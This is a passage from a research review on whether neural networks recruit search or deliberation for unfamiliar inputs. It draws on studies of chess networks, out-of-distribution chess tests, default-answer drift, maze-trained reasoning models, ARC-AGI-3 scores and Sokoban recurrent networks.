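Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move in a sequence and evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play. The components involved varied with the type of position. For example, one component was especially important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, but less important in other puzzles. Look-ahead in this network may therefore be a set of related, partly specialised processes. Because the differences depended on the kind of tactic, they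 do not show how the network responds to unfamiliar positions.

The network can also find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues traced many of the lost winning moves described earlier to a preference for safe play that grows in the later layers. When they reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, it recovered 71.7% of those puzzles. Across a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more and lost 129.

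The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, and the puzzle positions had most likely never occurred in training. Sandmann and colleagues calculated that the training procedure would have favoured the winning move if those positions had occurred. So the preference looks like a useful habit applied where it does not fit. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, people's habitual response was ready first, and the correct one replaced it if there was time. In Leela, a habit-like preference instead replaces the correct move at the end. More processing therefore does not always favour deliberation over habit.

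### Chess positions that training left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied a different chess network, which they had trained to copy the moves of Stockfish, a program that searches. They removed certain positions from its training, such as those with three queens of one colour, and then tested it on them:

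| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97% | 30% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90% | 2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 68% |

The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them to strange boards, but it often chose worse moves there. Comparing its moves with Stockfish's top move is an imperfect test, since a player with three queens may have many winning moves. In puzzles, where one move is usually much better than the rest, the network did almost as well with unfamiliar sets of pieces as with familiar ones.

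Whole games also gave mixed results. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Against people and programs on a public website, however, its rating was about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings, so the shuffle hurts them too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. The network's lower placing against Stockfish does not show that it copes with novelty worse than people do.

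In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network came last against five versions of a program built for such variants. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, where it had a goal it had never trained on. Capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess, so learned preferences could explain many of these wins. The researchers did not examine the network's internal workings for look-ahead, and its results can be explained without a search process that switches on for unfamiliar boards.

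### Drifting towards a default answer

Some networks do something much simpler with unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs usually came to one constant answer, which was often close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For example, if 70% of the training pictures showed cats and 30% showed dogs, the network's answer would move towards a 70% chance of a cat as a picture became less like the training pictures, whatever it showed.

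Kang and colleagues attribute this to how signals pass through the layers. Training adapts each layer's connections to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. Each layer also adds constants that do not depend on the input, and these come to dominate the output.

This is almost the opposite of a reserve, because the input influences the answer less just when it may need closer attention. But the default can be useful if developers choose it well. The researchers trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess would earn −3.5 on average, so the best single response to give to every input is to decline. These networks tended to become cautious on unfamiliar inputs without a separate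 novelty detector.

The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a network. The experiments mostly involved recognising images, a task with little need for a sequence of steps. They give good reason not to assume that every network has a reserve, but they do not rule one out in networks that learned to plan.

### Default answers in language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examined fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. When a language model received a question outside its knowledge, its wrong answer tended to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those answers were "I don't know", the model could learn to give the same answer to other unfamiliar questions. Its response to unfamiliar questions was therefore partly a default learned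 in fine-tuning.

Small models that have not been trained on human feedback may show no extra caution on unfamiliar questions. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted phrases such as "not sure" in the answers of such models. English models used them about 4% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model trained on classical Chinese used them less often on unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than on familiar ones (8.3%). The tests used few questions, and a model can contain a signal of uncertainty without putting it into words.

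*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedges carried some information, but most errors had none. The models also attempted 471 questions that left out what they were about, and they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of those answers. These questions were incomplete, which is different from being unfamiliar.

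A model may also notice a problem without changing what it does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gave models short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. In the examples it describes, models wrote that the text was unreadable and often named a sensible response, such as asking for clarification, but then kept generating text, sometimes repeating themselves until they reached the length limit. The paper selected these examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so they don't show how often models fail. The examples show why detection and control need separate tests, as Shallice's distinction between checking and biasing would suggest.

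### Does written reasoning respond to difficulty or to novelty?

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this text could serve as a convenient measure of deliberation, and it often increases with difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examined models working on programming, mathematics and logic problems. Difficulty was related to the pattern of activity inside the models even after the researchers adjusted for text length. The difference between reasoning models and similar models without that training was clearest in programming. A change in the pattern of activity does not necessarily mean that a model is searching for a solution.

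*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that models proposed hypotheses more often as mathematics problems became harder.

A problem's difficulty and its familiarity can vary independently. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, separated the two by training a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example included the steps taken by A\*, a standard search program, followed by the shortest path. The number of steps A\* needed gave an exact measure of difficulty. The training mazes all came from one generating method, so the researchers could use other methods to make unfamiliar ones.

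On new mazes of the familiar kind, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and it tended to write more when A\* needed more steps. On some other kinds of maze, the length of its text had no relation to difficulty. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, which are about as easy as a path-finding problem can be. On some of these grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens, the small units of text that language models process.

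Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how far a problem is from the training data. Their results support the weaker claim that length stops tracking difficulty when problems become unfamiliar, but don't show that it rises steadily with unfamiliarity. Their model learned only by imitating A\*, whereas large reasoning models usually receive rewards for correct answers and train on far more varied problems, so they may not fail as badly on easy new problems.

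Larger models do not always stop reasoning at a sensible point either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about what other people believe and found that errors on the most complex set of problems clustered among the longest responses. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found no clear relation between length and accuracy across areas of mathematics, and longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy. The extra length may not cause the errors, because a model may write more on problems it would have failed anyway. Post-error slowing in people is similarly hard to interpret, since people can slow down without becoming more accurate.

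To test whether a model writes the right amount for a problem, researchers have to vary how much it writes on that problem. They did something similar with the Sokoban network by adding waiting steps, which improved its performance.

It is also unclear what triggers backtracking. In the Sokoban network, a wall sends negative activation back along a planned route. Bush and colleagues compare the network's revised plans with the self-corrections in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reward. The language model might write a correction because it has detected a contradiction, or because it has learned to write "wait" after a certain kind of step. Researchers could test this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether it revises them more often than equally unusual but valid steps.

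### New games and research tasks

ARC-AGI-3, a recent test of how players handle novelty, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that at launch, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

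An AI system can therefore now work out unfamiliar games that all its predecessors failed to solve. The 30-point difference between setups means that part of this success depends on how the model connects to the game. The scores also do not show whether the model uses a reserve. The processes that solve a new game may also be active on a familiar one. The model may have switched to those processes when its first approach failed, or it may have explored from the start because it had learned that such games require it.

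Models were less flexible on research tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and described the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

Differences in feedback may explain part of the contrast. A game responds to every move, so a wrong idea about its rules soon produces a surprising result. A mediocre research plan may produce no such signal, and a model that revises only after one will keep its first attempt. The tasks also differ in many other ways, including their length and how people judge the results, so this explanation needs a direct test.

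### Why written reasoning does not reveal a hidden search

When a model solves a new problem by writing out its reasoning, the search for a solution may happen through the text, even if no single forward pass searches. Each pass may need only a learned response to the text so far, just as someone can do long multiplication on paper by recalling simple arithmetic facts and following a procedure.

A model can write text that describes a search without carrying out a search that works. Palod and colleagues' maze model wrote in the format of a search program but failed to cross an empty grid. Leela looks ahead without writing anything, so a network may search internally even when it writes no reasoning. To find a hidden search, researchers have to examine activity inside the network, or at least test the model when it cannot write intermediate steps.

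### Comparing the results with the five conditions

As the previous section described, a search process could take place in a single forward pass, the repeated steps of a recurrent network, written reasoning, or software outside the network. The table shows which of these applies to each system and compares the system with the five conditions for a reserve.

| System | Place | Little used on familiar inputs | Recruited by a signal at the time | Serves many tasks | Improves the outcome | Removal does more harm in unfamiliar cases |
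|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | Recurrent steps | No | Partly, a poor plan leads to more time | Separate training for each game | Yes | Not compared |
| Leela's look-ahead | Forward pass | Not tested in simple positions | Not known | Chess only | Often, but later layers can override it | Not compared |
| Leela's external search | Outside software | No | No, it is part of the engine's normal operation | Chess only | Yes | Not compared |
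| Network that copies Stockfish | Forward pass | No search identified | No search identified | Chess only | Play often worsens on strange boards | Not tested |
| Networks that drift to a default | Forward pass | No reserve found | No separate signal needed | Seen with images and text | Only if the default suits the task | Not tested |
| Small maze model | Written reasoning | No | No | Mazes only | Not on empty grids | Not tested |
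| Large reasoning models | Written reasoning | Partly, they often write less on easier problems | Partly, length often follows difficulty | Yes | Mixed | Not tested |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Written reasoning, perhaps with outside software | Not known | Not known | Many games | Yes | Not tested |

The last column is the largest gap, and the Sokoban network may be the easiest place to start filling it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased the information that the network's route-holding units had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other units reduced it by 10.5%. They ran this test only on levels like those in training. The next step would be to repeat it on levels where a wall appears without warning, and on ordinary levels that are equally hard for the intact network.
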